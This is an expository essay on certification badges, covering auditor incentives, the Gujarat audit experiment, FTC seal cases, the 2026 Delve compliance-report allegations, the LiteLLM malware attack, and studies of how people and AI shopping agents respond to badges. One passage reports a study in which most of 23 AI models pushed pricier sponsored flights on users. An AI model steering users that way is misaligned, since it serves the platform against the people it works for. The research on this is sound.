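Lizzeri finds nearly the opposite, that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. His model assumes that buyers draw correct conclusions from what they see and that certifiers cannot lie, so a certifier can win business from good sellers by revealing more. In the model of Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, a certifier can win business by rating applicants too favourably, and trusting investors do not punish it. Whether competition improves a badge therefore depends heavily on how sceptical its readers are.

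### Changing who pays the auditor

Comparing certifiers with different payment arrangements is difficult because they usually differ in other ways too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem with an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. Because the audits were compulsory, adverse selection among applicants mattered much less than for a voluntary seal, although about three in ten plants failed to submit a report in a given year.

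Under the scheme's rules, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

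The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for two years. Under the reform, they chose each plant's auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

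Near the end of the second year, the engineers also carried out back-checks at a sample of plants under the usual system. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but in the back-checks 59% were over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

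The results for all pollutants together can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for the word "compliant" in an auditor's report. The last two rows below are approximate because they assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
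| Chance that a reading reported as compliant really was | 66% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "compliant" report | 1.5 | 7 |

The gap between auditors and back-checks fell from 29 percentage points to about 5, as false reports of compliance dropped by roughly 80%. Some misreporting continued after the reform, with auditors putting 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

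Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system. The reform therefore probably didn't work by attracting more honest auditors. The same firm could be fairly reliable or quite unreliable depending on who had hired it, so people who rely on an audit need to know who hired the firm as well as its name.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three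 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator was most likely to punish them if reports were accurate. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by a factor of ten, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

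The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still fake the readings if nobody checked them, and back-checks alone would do less if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for its effect. But accuracy pay began for all these auditors at once, so that estimate relies on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors might eventually collude with the people who check them.

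### Competing for lenient customers

In Gujarat, plants could choose a lenient auditor, but the experiment did not vary how many auditors they could choose from. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the effect of competition using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could do so by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Most stations also sold repairs, so losing a customer cost them far more than the test fee of $11 or $27.

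Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points, after adjusting for its model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since the average pass rate was 93%, that is a little more than one extra pass for every hundred failures. If no station had had a nearby rival, about 39,000 of the passes over the whole period would have been failures, equal to roughly 2% of all failures. The first rival appears to raise the pass rate about three times as much as the average rival does.

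Other patterns in the data suggest that leniency is the cause. Stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those run by city governments and universities, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours. Competition had a strong effect on cars built before 2001 but almost none on newer ones, because the rules made it easier to pass an older car by erasing its stored fault codes just before the test. New stations, which needed to win customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to switch stations, showed no significant effect.

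Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation, because stations choose where to open and areas with many stations may differ in ways the data do not capture. Competition explains only part of the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed an older type of test passed fraudulently. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the new limits took effect.

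Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Becker and Milbourn (2011), cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose when a third major agency entered the bond market. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors, and their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

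These studies support the view that competition lowers standards when certifiers can manipulate the result and the paying customer wants a pass. A driver is happy to get an undeserved pass on an emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in where the car is tested.

### Two sellers of website seals

The FTC has brought cases against two companies that sold seals to websites. One of them, ControlScan, offered privacy and security seals to online shops from about October 2005. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) compares what shoppers could read on each seal or by clicking it with what ControlScan did in many instances.

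| Seal | What ControlScan told shoppers | What it did, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Personal information is safe with this site | Checked the firm's address, ownership and domain registration |
| Verified Secure | "Verified", next to today's date | Scanned the site once a week |
| Registered Member | The site is working towards the payment card industry's security standards | Gave the seal to sites whose scan had found an actual or potential severe vulnerability, and did not require them to fix it |
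| Privacy Protected | The site's privacy statement and practices meet strict requirements | Confirmed that the site had posted a privacy policy |
| Privacy Reviewed | ControlScan has reviewed the site's privacy policy | Gave the seal to sites that had not posted one |

In about July 2007, ControlScan introduced the Registered Member and Privacy Reviewed seals for firms that had failed to qualify for its stronger ones. This let it keep customers it would otherwise have had to turn away. A site got either seal by failing a check, so a shopper who understood the system would have treated it as a warning. But the seals carried a prize ribbon and a shield, and nothing on them indicated the failure.

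All the seals also displayed the current date, which software updated every day. ControlScan did not review any site daily, and it did no continuing review for three of the five seals, so the date made old checks look recent.

ControlScan settled in February 2010. The FTC (2010) announced a judgment of $750,000 but suspended it because the company could not pay. Its founder and former chief executive gave up $102,000 in a separate settlement. ControlScan had to notify the websites displaying its seals and require them to take the seals down. The settlements were not an admission that the company had broken the law.

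TRUSTe's published rules required members to be recertified every year, which was supposed to catch changes in their privacy policies, ownership or business model. The FTC's *Complaint* (2015) alleges that TRUSTe skipped this annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. Members had to display a seal that linked to a page on TRUSTe's website, where visitors could confirm that the seal was valid and see its dates. A visitor could therefore authenticate a seal without learning that TRUSTe had skipped the latest review.

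The complaint also concerned TRUSTe's status. After TRUSTe changed from a non-profit to a for-profit company in July 2008, it kept recertifying some members whose privacy policies still described it as a non-profit, in wording it had given them. Non-profit status would not have protected readers, though they may well have trusted a non-profit certifier more. TRUSTe was still a non-profit when Edelman found that its members were worse than other sites, and when it began missing reviews. It depended on its members' fees both before and after the change.

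TRUSTe settled with the FTC in November 2014 for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and requires more detailed records and reports on its seal for children's privacy. TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Fox Business' *FTC says firm that offered online privacy certificates didn't check compliance* reported that TRUSTe said it regretted falling short of its own standards, had conducted reviews in most cases and had since fixed the problems.

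TRUSTe's defence may be true, but a shopper looking at a particular site still could not tell whether that site was one of the exceptions.

### Where the issuer-pays model works

A badge can be worth something even when its holder paid for it. *Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett, 2011) notes that people generally assume certifiers have a financial incentive to be accurate, and some paid certifiers do have a strong one. Product safety laboratories are the usual example. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, and the laboratory typically keeps the exact results confidential. Its pass/fail mark looks much like a website seal and gives shoppers no more detail than one.

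The difference is in the chance of exposure, q, and the loss it would cause, L. When a kettle catches fire, the owner notices, investigators can examine what is left, and the mark is on the product, whereas junk mail leaves no comparable evidence. A large laboratory also has thousands of other customers to lose, and many of the people who rely on its mark, such as retailers and insurers, deal with it repeatedly and can learn from failures. For a safety laboratory, q and L may therefore be so large that no single fee is worth a dishonest pass.

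Legal liability can raise the cost further if injured people can sue the certifier. It works best against certifiers with substantial assets. ControlScan could not pay the $750,000 judgment, and a larger one would do little more to deter a certifier in that position.

Laboratories often test against standards they did not write. Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* that a separate body such as ISO may set the standard that a paid certifier applies. The certifier then cannot attract more applicants by quietly changing what a pass requires, although it can still test carelessly. TRUSTe and ControlScan, by contrast, wrote the rules for their own seals.

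There are also theoretical arguments for letting sellers pay. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, compare certification that sellers buy to signal quality with certification that buyers buy to inspect a product. They favour payment by sellers because, in their model, buyers can learn from a seller's decision not to get certified. A certifier paid by buyers benefits from keeping the market somewhat opaque, since buyers who already know the quality have no reason to pay for an inspection. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier gives sellers a reason to improve their products, though quality remains lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed. Both arguments concern what an accurate certifier chooses to reveal, so neither addresses the concern that a certifier will pass applicants who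 should fail.

Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this was not enough to keep auditors honest. They expect reputation to work better where a few large auditors dominate, in line with Strausz's model, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not reliably produced accurate reporting without oversight.

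Having someone else pay the certifier is often impractical. If buyers pay, one of them can share the result with the rest, and the certifier may not recover its costs. A central pool needs someone with the authority to assign auditors. The regulator in Gujarat had that authority, but readers of a voluntary seal don't. Random rechecks are easier to copy because they can be added without changing who pays. SiteAdvisor's robots ran similar checks on TRUSTe's members without TRUSTe's cooperation, although TRUSTe faced no automatic penalty when they found a bad one.

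## A 2026 case: disputed security compliance reports

Software companies that want business customers usually have to show that they protect customers' data. The standard ways to do this are a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, and the company being examined normally pays for both. Delve is a start-up that helped companies obtain these documents. In March 2026 a group of customers, writing on Substack as DeepDelver, accused it of faking much of the process (*Delve*, 2026). The company denies the allegations.

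### Reports and certificates

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, which are safeguards such as access reviews, backups and staff training. It covers security by default and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only a licensed certified public accountant may sign it, under standards set by the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. The Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that SOC 2 is an attestation, not a certification, and provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

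A Type I report assesses whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over an observation period, which was three months for many of Delve's customers. Type II is stronger evidence. A company can write a good backup policy in a day, but a Type II auditor should ask for proof that the company made the backups.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits a company and issues a certificate if the company meets the standard. The body does not have to be an accounting firm or be accredited. The certificate confirms that the company meets the standard, whereas a SOC 2 report lists each control with the auditor's test and result.

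### How a report becomes a logo

DeepDelver describes the usual parts of a SOC 2 report. The auditor's opinion comes first, followed by management's signed statement and a description of the company's systems. The longest part lists the controls, tests and results, and the company may add comments at the end. Problems usually appear among the test results. A control may have failed in some of the cases the auditor examined, or the auditor may have been unable to test it because nothing triggered it. The report may also rely on a cloud host's own SOC 2 report for everything the host does.

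Company websites show very little of this. The company behind LiteLLM, a program that gives developers a single interface to more than 100 language models, listed SOC 2 Type I and ISO 27001 as "Certified" in a short table in its 2025 documentation. It also promised a Type II "certificate" by 15 April 2025, although that audit was still in progress and the company couldn't know what the auditor would find. Only customers on the enterprise plan could request the reports, so other users saw the word "Certified" without the exceptions or exclusions they contained.

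Some companies claim more on their websites than a report could support. According to DeepDelver, new Delve customers could publish a "trust page" listing their security measures before doing any work. One customer's page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and data recovery exercises. The customer had done neither, and the list did not change after the audit.

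### The leaked reports

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to get companies compliant in days instead of months. In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of its customers that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their draft audit reports. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak to customers but said the email's claims about fraudulent audits were false. DeepDelver analysed the files and published them, so others can repeat the counts.

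The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them contained the same awkward sentence about security software. This count shows only that the 493 reports share a sentence, though some later accounts describe them as nearly identical. Two other odd sentences appeared in 493 and 492 reports. They came from the description of each company's systems, which could reasonably start from a template.

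The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports said that the auditor could not test the same four controls. Three were untestable because, supposedly, none of the companies had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer during the observation period. Even if 95% of companies keep every customer for three months, the chance that 259 independent companies all do so is about one in 590,000. The reports said that the fourth control, cybersecurity insurance, could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents, but an auditor can check for insurance by asking to see the policy.

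Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions even though the customer had not yet supplied a company description, network diagram or signature. Rows of test data in the spreadsheet, filled with random keystrokes, had also produced reports with conclusions. One draft had one audit firm's cover and another's licence number.

Drafts can change, so the case against the auditors depends on whether the final reports differ from the drafts. DeepDelver says that final reports published by Delve's customers had the same text as the drafts, and gives two companies as examples. If the final versions generally match the drafts, the auditors cannot have tested each company properly. An auditor who tested everything and found no problems might leave a draft unchanged, but that is hard to believe of 259 reports with the same unlikely results.

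The other evidence against the auditors is weaker. DeepDelver alleges that two firms handled more than 99% of recent customers, operated from India behind US mailbox addresses and approved whatever Delve sent them. A representative reportedly offered SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together for less than $2,000. A price that low justifies a closer look, but it does not prove that a particular audit was fake. The leak also provides much less evidence about ISO 27001, since the 81 ISO files were forms, not audit reports.

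### Delve's account

Delve replied on 20 March, a day or so after the allegations appeared. The table compares the allegations with Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*.

| Subject | DeepDelver | Delve |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reports | Delve generates them, including the auditor's conclusions | Delve provides a draft; independent auditors then test the controls and issue the final report |
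| Shared wording | It comes from a Delve template and replaces real audit work | Standard controls and auditors' own templates make overlap normal |
| Ready-made board minutes and forms | They are fake evidence of events that never happened | They are starting points that customers must review and edit |
| Auditors | They sign without checking | They are independent and accredited, and customers can choose their own |

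Delve therefore accepts that it provided drafts, templates and pre-filled documents, but not that anyone faked an audit. By its own account, the customer receives the draft before the auditor tests the controls. Delve doesn't explain why the leaked drafts already contained test results. Standard controls explain why many companies would have similarly worded backup policies, but not why they would all have the same test results.

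On 24 March Delve offered customers free re-audits, penetration tests and letters from their auditors. It also promised to label templates more clearly as guidance and to let customers see its communications with auditors. Delve said that it stood by its work, and its offer of re-audits is not an admission that the first audits were false.

In a video on 3 April, Delve's founders called the allegations a "coordinated smear campaign" and blamed a cyberattack, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. The start-up investor Y Combinator had already cut ties with Delve. In a public apology reported by Infinity Compliance (2026), the chief executive acknowledged operational gaps during rapid growth and said that Delve had a new network of auditors. Neither the apology nor Y Combinator's decision proves that the audits were fraudulent.

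As of December 2026, there is no known official finding for or against Delve or the auditors named in the allegations. A state accountancy board or an ISO accreditation body could be conducting an unannounced investigation.

### The accountants' response

In February 2026, before the allegations appeared, *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy warned auditors that unrealistic deadlines, or a referring platform's promises of favourable outcomes, could call their independence into question. In April the AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) said that business arrangements between auditors and SOC 2 software vendors could significantly threaten compliance with its code of conduct. An auditor that gets most of its work through one platform has much the same incentive to issue favourable reports as one paid directly by its client, and it could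 lose far more work by refusing once.

Other accountants check audit firms through peer review only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May the AICPA told reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal problems. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers may compare several engagements, often about five, when they see warning signs such as deadlines that look unreasonable. If risk assessments, sample sizes, tests and reports are identical across engagements because the auditor did not respond to each client's risks, the work does not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed audits.

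Under this guidance, standardisation cannot excuse identical audit work. Companies may use the same controls, but the auditor still has to assess each company's own risks. The guidance names no firm, so it is not a finding about Delve.

### Malware in LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, the day Delve offered its re-audits, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These versions sent the attackers passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers that ran them. The following week LiteLLM had about 3.5 million downloads in one day, according to TechInformed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but an alert from NHS Digital (2026) says three hours. Users of LiteLLM's cloud service and official Docker image were not affected.

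Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which supplies AI training data, confirmed it had suffered a major data breach through the attack. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project* (2026) reported that LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 badges through Delve and still displayed both on its website the next day.

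A tampered security scanner was a more direct cause of the attack than the audit. Attackers had already altered the scanner, Trivy, which LiteLLM ran whenever it built its software. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses: LiteLLM did not fix which version of Trivy it used, all build steps shared one environment, and long-lived release credentials were stored there. The tampered scanner could therefore read the credentials, which the attackers used to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

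A thorough audit might have led LiteLLM to fix one of these weaknesses. SOC 2 includes a criterion on managing vendors, and an auditor might have objected to how LiteLLM stored its credentials. But auditors mainly test the controls a company lists, and those may not have covered these details of the build system. LiteLLM gave out its reports only on request, so outsiders can't tell what its auditor examined. Both badges also concern the company's general practices, not the safety of each new release.

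An attack on one customer also doesn't show that Delve's customers were less secure than others. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers. If 1% of them had a serious public incident each year, there would be about 17 a year even if every audit had been excellent. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* therefore adds little without a comparison of incident rates between Delve's customers and similar companies that used other auditors.

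LiteLLM left Delve and said on 30 March that it would redo its SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certifications with Vanta, a rival platform, and independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced that the recertification was complete but did not mention ISO 27001.

### Why few people looked

Customers had good reasons to want the badge quickly. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how large buyers' purchasing departments ask for a SOC 2 report, sales teams hurry to get one, and everyone then moves on. Delve advertised that it helped companies "close deals quicker". According to DeepDelver, Delve told one customer that compliance would take ten hours of work, and it cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. The customer knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it had no time to rewrite them.

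Many buyers accepted the badge and ticked a box without opening the resulting report. Others asked for proof, such as the penetration test report, and the customer lost several deals because it could not answer honestly.

DeepDelver also says that Delve told customers none of them had ever failed an audit. Companies usually prepare until they are ready, so a high pass rate alone doesn't show that the audits were inadequate. But if careful and careless companies all passed without real tests, the badge's likelihood ratio would depend only on who applied. An offer of compliance in ten hours should appeal most to companies that have done the least about security.

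Demand for SOC 2 reports survived the affair. In June 2026 Scytale, another compliance vendor, used billboards and an LED truck at New York's Tech Week to tell start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they did not have. Constantin (2026) described the campaign in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing*.

### Comparing many reports

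A buyer with only one of the leaked reports would have had little reason to suspect it. Even two reports side by side did not look alike, because logos and company descriptions of different lengths pushed the shared text onto different pages. A text search across all the reports found the shared text easily.

An automated reader could do the same for a large buyer, an insurer or anyone else who holds many reports, if confidentiality terms allow it. If an audit firm copies its results into every report, comparing two reports is enough to expose it. If it copies them into 20% of its reports, a random sample of five has a 26% chance of including at least two copies, and a sample of 50 is almost certain to include at least two. Software can check the auditors too. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) describes how the compliance vendor Secureframe collected 24,041 peer review records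 and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits.

The comparison should focus on the auditor's tests and results, since honest reports may share a template for everything else. Exact matching will stop working if a dishonest firm uses a language model to reword each report. Implausible facts, such as hundreds of companies that never lose a customer, are harder to disguise, and a buyer can check some of them by asking the company for the underlying records.

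## How people and AI shopping agents respond to badges

Business customers often accept a SOC 2 badge without opening the report behind it. Online shoppers usually have no report to open, so a badge's influence depends on what they think it means. AI shopping agents also respond to badges. Researchers can measure agents' responses more precisely than people's by repeating the same purchase thousands of times with and without the badge.

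### How people read website seals

Most research on website seals has found that they raise shoppers' trust and make them feel better protected, according to *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024). Shoppers who trust a certifier extend some of that trust to the sites that carry its seal, an effect known as trust transference.

People easily assume that a badge covers more than it does. Lins and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the certifier had approved the firm's business practices. This supports Edelman's impression that users treated privacy seals as general signs of good business practice.

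The favourable findings may partly reflect the design of the studies, many of which used well-known seals, such as those of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, and presented them positively. Yet Edelman found that TRUSTe's members were less trustworthy than other sites. An experiment in which TRUSTe's seal raises trust can't show that the trust is deserved.

Lins and colleagues ran an online experiment with 757 participants to study what happens when people doubt a seal. They distinguish disbelief in the seal's claims from mistrust of the certifier. Participants were more sceptical if they thought a site might be using the seal dishonestly, if they thought the seal did not match the site's real quality, or if they doubted the certifier's expertise, honesty or objectivity. Lins and colleagues mention a certifier's financial dependence on its customers as one reason for doubting the certifier, which is the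 usual objection to the issuer-pays model.

In the experiment, sceptical participants felt less protected and trusted the site less because they suspected it was trying to manipulate them. This could explain why some consumers in a survey, also cited by Lins and colleagues, trusted a website less when it displayed a seal. A shop that pays for a doubtful seal may be worse off than if it had none.

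These results concern people's impressions of a site and do not show whether participants doubted the right seals. Scepticism protects shoppers only if they direct it mainly at the seals that worse sites hold. Someone who distrusts every seal after reading about TRUSTe's missed reviews will avoid trusting a misleading seal but will also ignore informative ones.

Badges change what people buy as well as what they feel. Jin and Leslie found that Los Angeles restaurants earned about 5% more with an A grade than with a B. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* cites 2024 work by Lill and colleagues suggesting that product badges in online marketplaces meaningfully change how often shoppers click on a product and add it to their cart.

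### Labels on AI products

People have responded less consistently to labels on AI systems. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and could let an online bank's adviser invest it. One group had a robo-advisor, an automated investment service, and learned nothing about its quality. A second group learned that a reliable agency had certified the robo-advisor's processes as unbiased. A third learned that the robo-advisor had a formal verification, a mathematical proof that it would take their investment preferences into account. The last group had a certified human adviser.

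If people responded to the strength of the evidence, the proof should have had the largest effect, because a proof covers every possible input, while testers can try only some of them. A proof could show, for example, that the system will never recommend a risky portfolio to a risk-averse customer.

Neither the certificate nor the proof made much difference to participants' trust in the robo-advisor or to how much they let it invest, although the median investment was higher with the verified robo-advisor. The only effect the analysis found was on how well participants thought they understood the advisor.

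Participants then learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. A single investment can do well by luck, so its result is weak evidence of an adviser's skill. But neither label covered skill. A robo-advisor can be unbiased, follow its customers' preferences exactly and still choose poor investments, so participants had some reason to give the labels little weight.

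Tausch and colleagues summarise earlier studies with conflicting results. In 2008, Kim and colleagues found that labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants did not recognise or understand them. A 2016 study found that seals increased trust in online shops. In 2024, Wischnewski and colleagues found that certification labels had no effect on trust in AI systems. They suggested that a label raises trust only in systems that people do not already find trustworthy enough.

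What people say about badges is a poor guide to how they will respond to them. In survey data that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certifications or professional designations very important when looking for a financial adviser. But a certificate barely affected how much participants in the experiment chose to invest.

### A mock shop for AI agents

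*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tests how AI agents respond to the tags that marketplaces put on products. The tests use ACES, a mock online shop built for the study, which displays eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent received a screenshot of the page and a request to choose a good product for a typical person. It then put one product in the cart without opening any product pages.

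The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products' positions and varying their prices, ratings and review counts. They also attached three tags at random: "Overall Pick", "Sponsored" and a scarcity tag such as "Only 3 Remaining". Because the tags were random, tagged products were no better than others on average, so if agents chose them more or less often, the tag was the cause.

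To estimate the size of each effect, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model. It gives every product j on a page a score, Uⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product itself. The chance that the agent chooses product j is then:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

A tag that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. This raises a 10% chance of being chosen (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9). The table uses the same 10% starting chance for each model.

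| Model | With "Overall Pick" | With "Sponsored" | With 0.1 more stars | Price rise that cancels "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 8.9% | 15.4% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 8.0% | 20.3% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 7.9% | 16.0% | 138% |

All three models were more likely to choose a product tagged "Overall Pick". The tag had about the same effect on GPT-4.1 as an extra tenth of a star, but it more than quadrupled the chance of selection by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scarcity tag had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose a product.

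The last column is calculated from the fitted equation, in which the score falls with the logarithm of the price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on log price is −1.623, so the tag offsets a price rise of 92%, the value of r that solves 1.623 × ln(1 + r) = 1.06. By the same method, a seller would have to cut its price by about 8% to 14%, depending on the model, to make up for a "Sponsored" tag.

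Advertising may still help a product overall, because sponsored products often get better positions. In all three models, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row raised its score by more than the "Sponsored" tag lowered it, though only slightly more for Gemini.

Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study from Princeton and the University of Washington in which 23 models helped users book flights. Fifteen of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. In that study, the platform's incentives conflicted with users' interests, whereas agents in ACES had only the buyer's request to follow. This probably explains much of the contrast with the ACES results, since an agent may discount advertising when it works only for the buyer but promote it when it also serves a platform.

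In ACES, agents still favoured "Overall Pick" and avoided "Sponsored" when they received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot, so these effects do not depend on how the page looks. Telling the agents to ignore position and prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and reduced the advantage of "Overall Pick". Buyers can therefore weaken a badge's influence by telling the agent what they want.

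A model update can also change what an agent buys. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the preview version, market shares shifted substantially and the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row, although, as Columbia Business School points out, the listings had not changed. This example concerns positions and products rather than badges, but it is a reason to remeasure badge effects after each update. A later poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports effects in the same directions, with platform promotion raising a product's chances and sponsorship lowering them.

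### Putting a price on a cue

The simplest way to measure a badge's influence is to offer an agent two products that are identical except for the badge and count how often it chooses the badged one. Once the agent chooses that product every time, the count can't show whether one badge is stronger than another. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) avoids this problem by raising the badged product's price until the agent stops choosing it.

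They study cues, which here are single sentences that a seller could add to a listing. Let S(g) be the share of trials in which the agent chooses the product with the cue when it costs a proportion g more than the other one. The cue's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which that share falls to half:

price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

In each trial, the researchers showed the model two products with the same rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added the cue to one of them. The two products started at the same price, and the researchers then raised the price of the one with the cue in steps, up to a premium of 26%. They used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, with 24 trials for each pair at each of eight price levels. Testing one cue in one category took 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials, and the audit of seven models took 113,472.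 The two products in each pair carried the cue equally often and appeared first equally often.

The crossing point usually falls between two of the tested prices. If an agent chose the product with the cue 62% of the time at a 12% premium and 20% of the time at an 18% premium, a straight line between those points would cross 50% at a premium of about 13.7%.

The results for GPT-4o and headphones show how much a simple count can hide:

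| Sentence | Chosen at equal prices | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (The other product has "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the best-seller claim and the neutral sentence look equally powerful, but GPT-4o would pay only about 2% more for a product with the neutral sentence, compared with about $17 more on a $130 pair for one with the best-seller claim. Counting choices can even misrank cues. GPT-4o chose the scarcity message more often than the message about buyers keeping the product, but would pay far less extra for it.

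The sentence closest to a certification badge was "Recommended by audio experts." It was worth 19.8% of the price to GPT-4o, or about $26 on a $130 pair of headphones, although it named no expert and included no proof. On a coffee machine, the same sentence was worth only 1.9%, but this rose to 21.6% when the researchers replaced "audio experts" with experts from the right field.

GPT-4o therefore detected when the claimed expertise had nothing to do with the product, which is better than treating every endorsement as general praise. But an endorsement from audio experts is an obvious mismatch for a coffee machine. The audit did not test anything like a payment-security seal on a shop that fails to deliver, which is a subtler mismatch.

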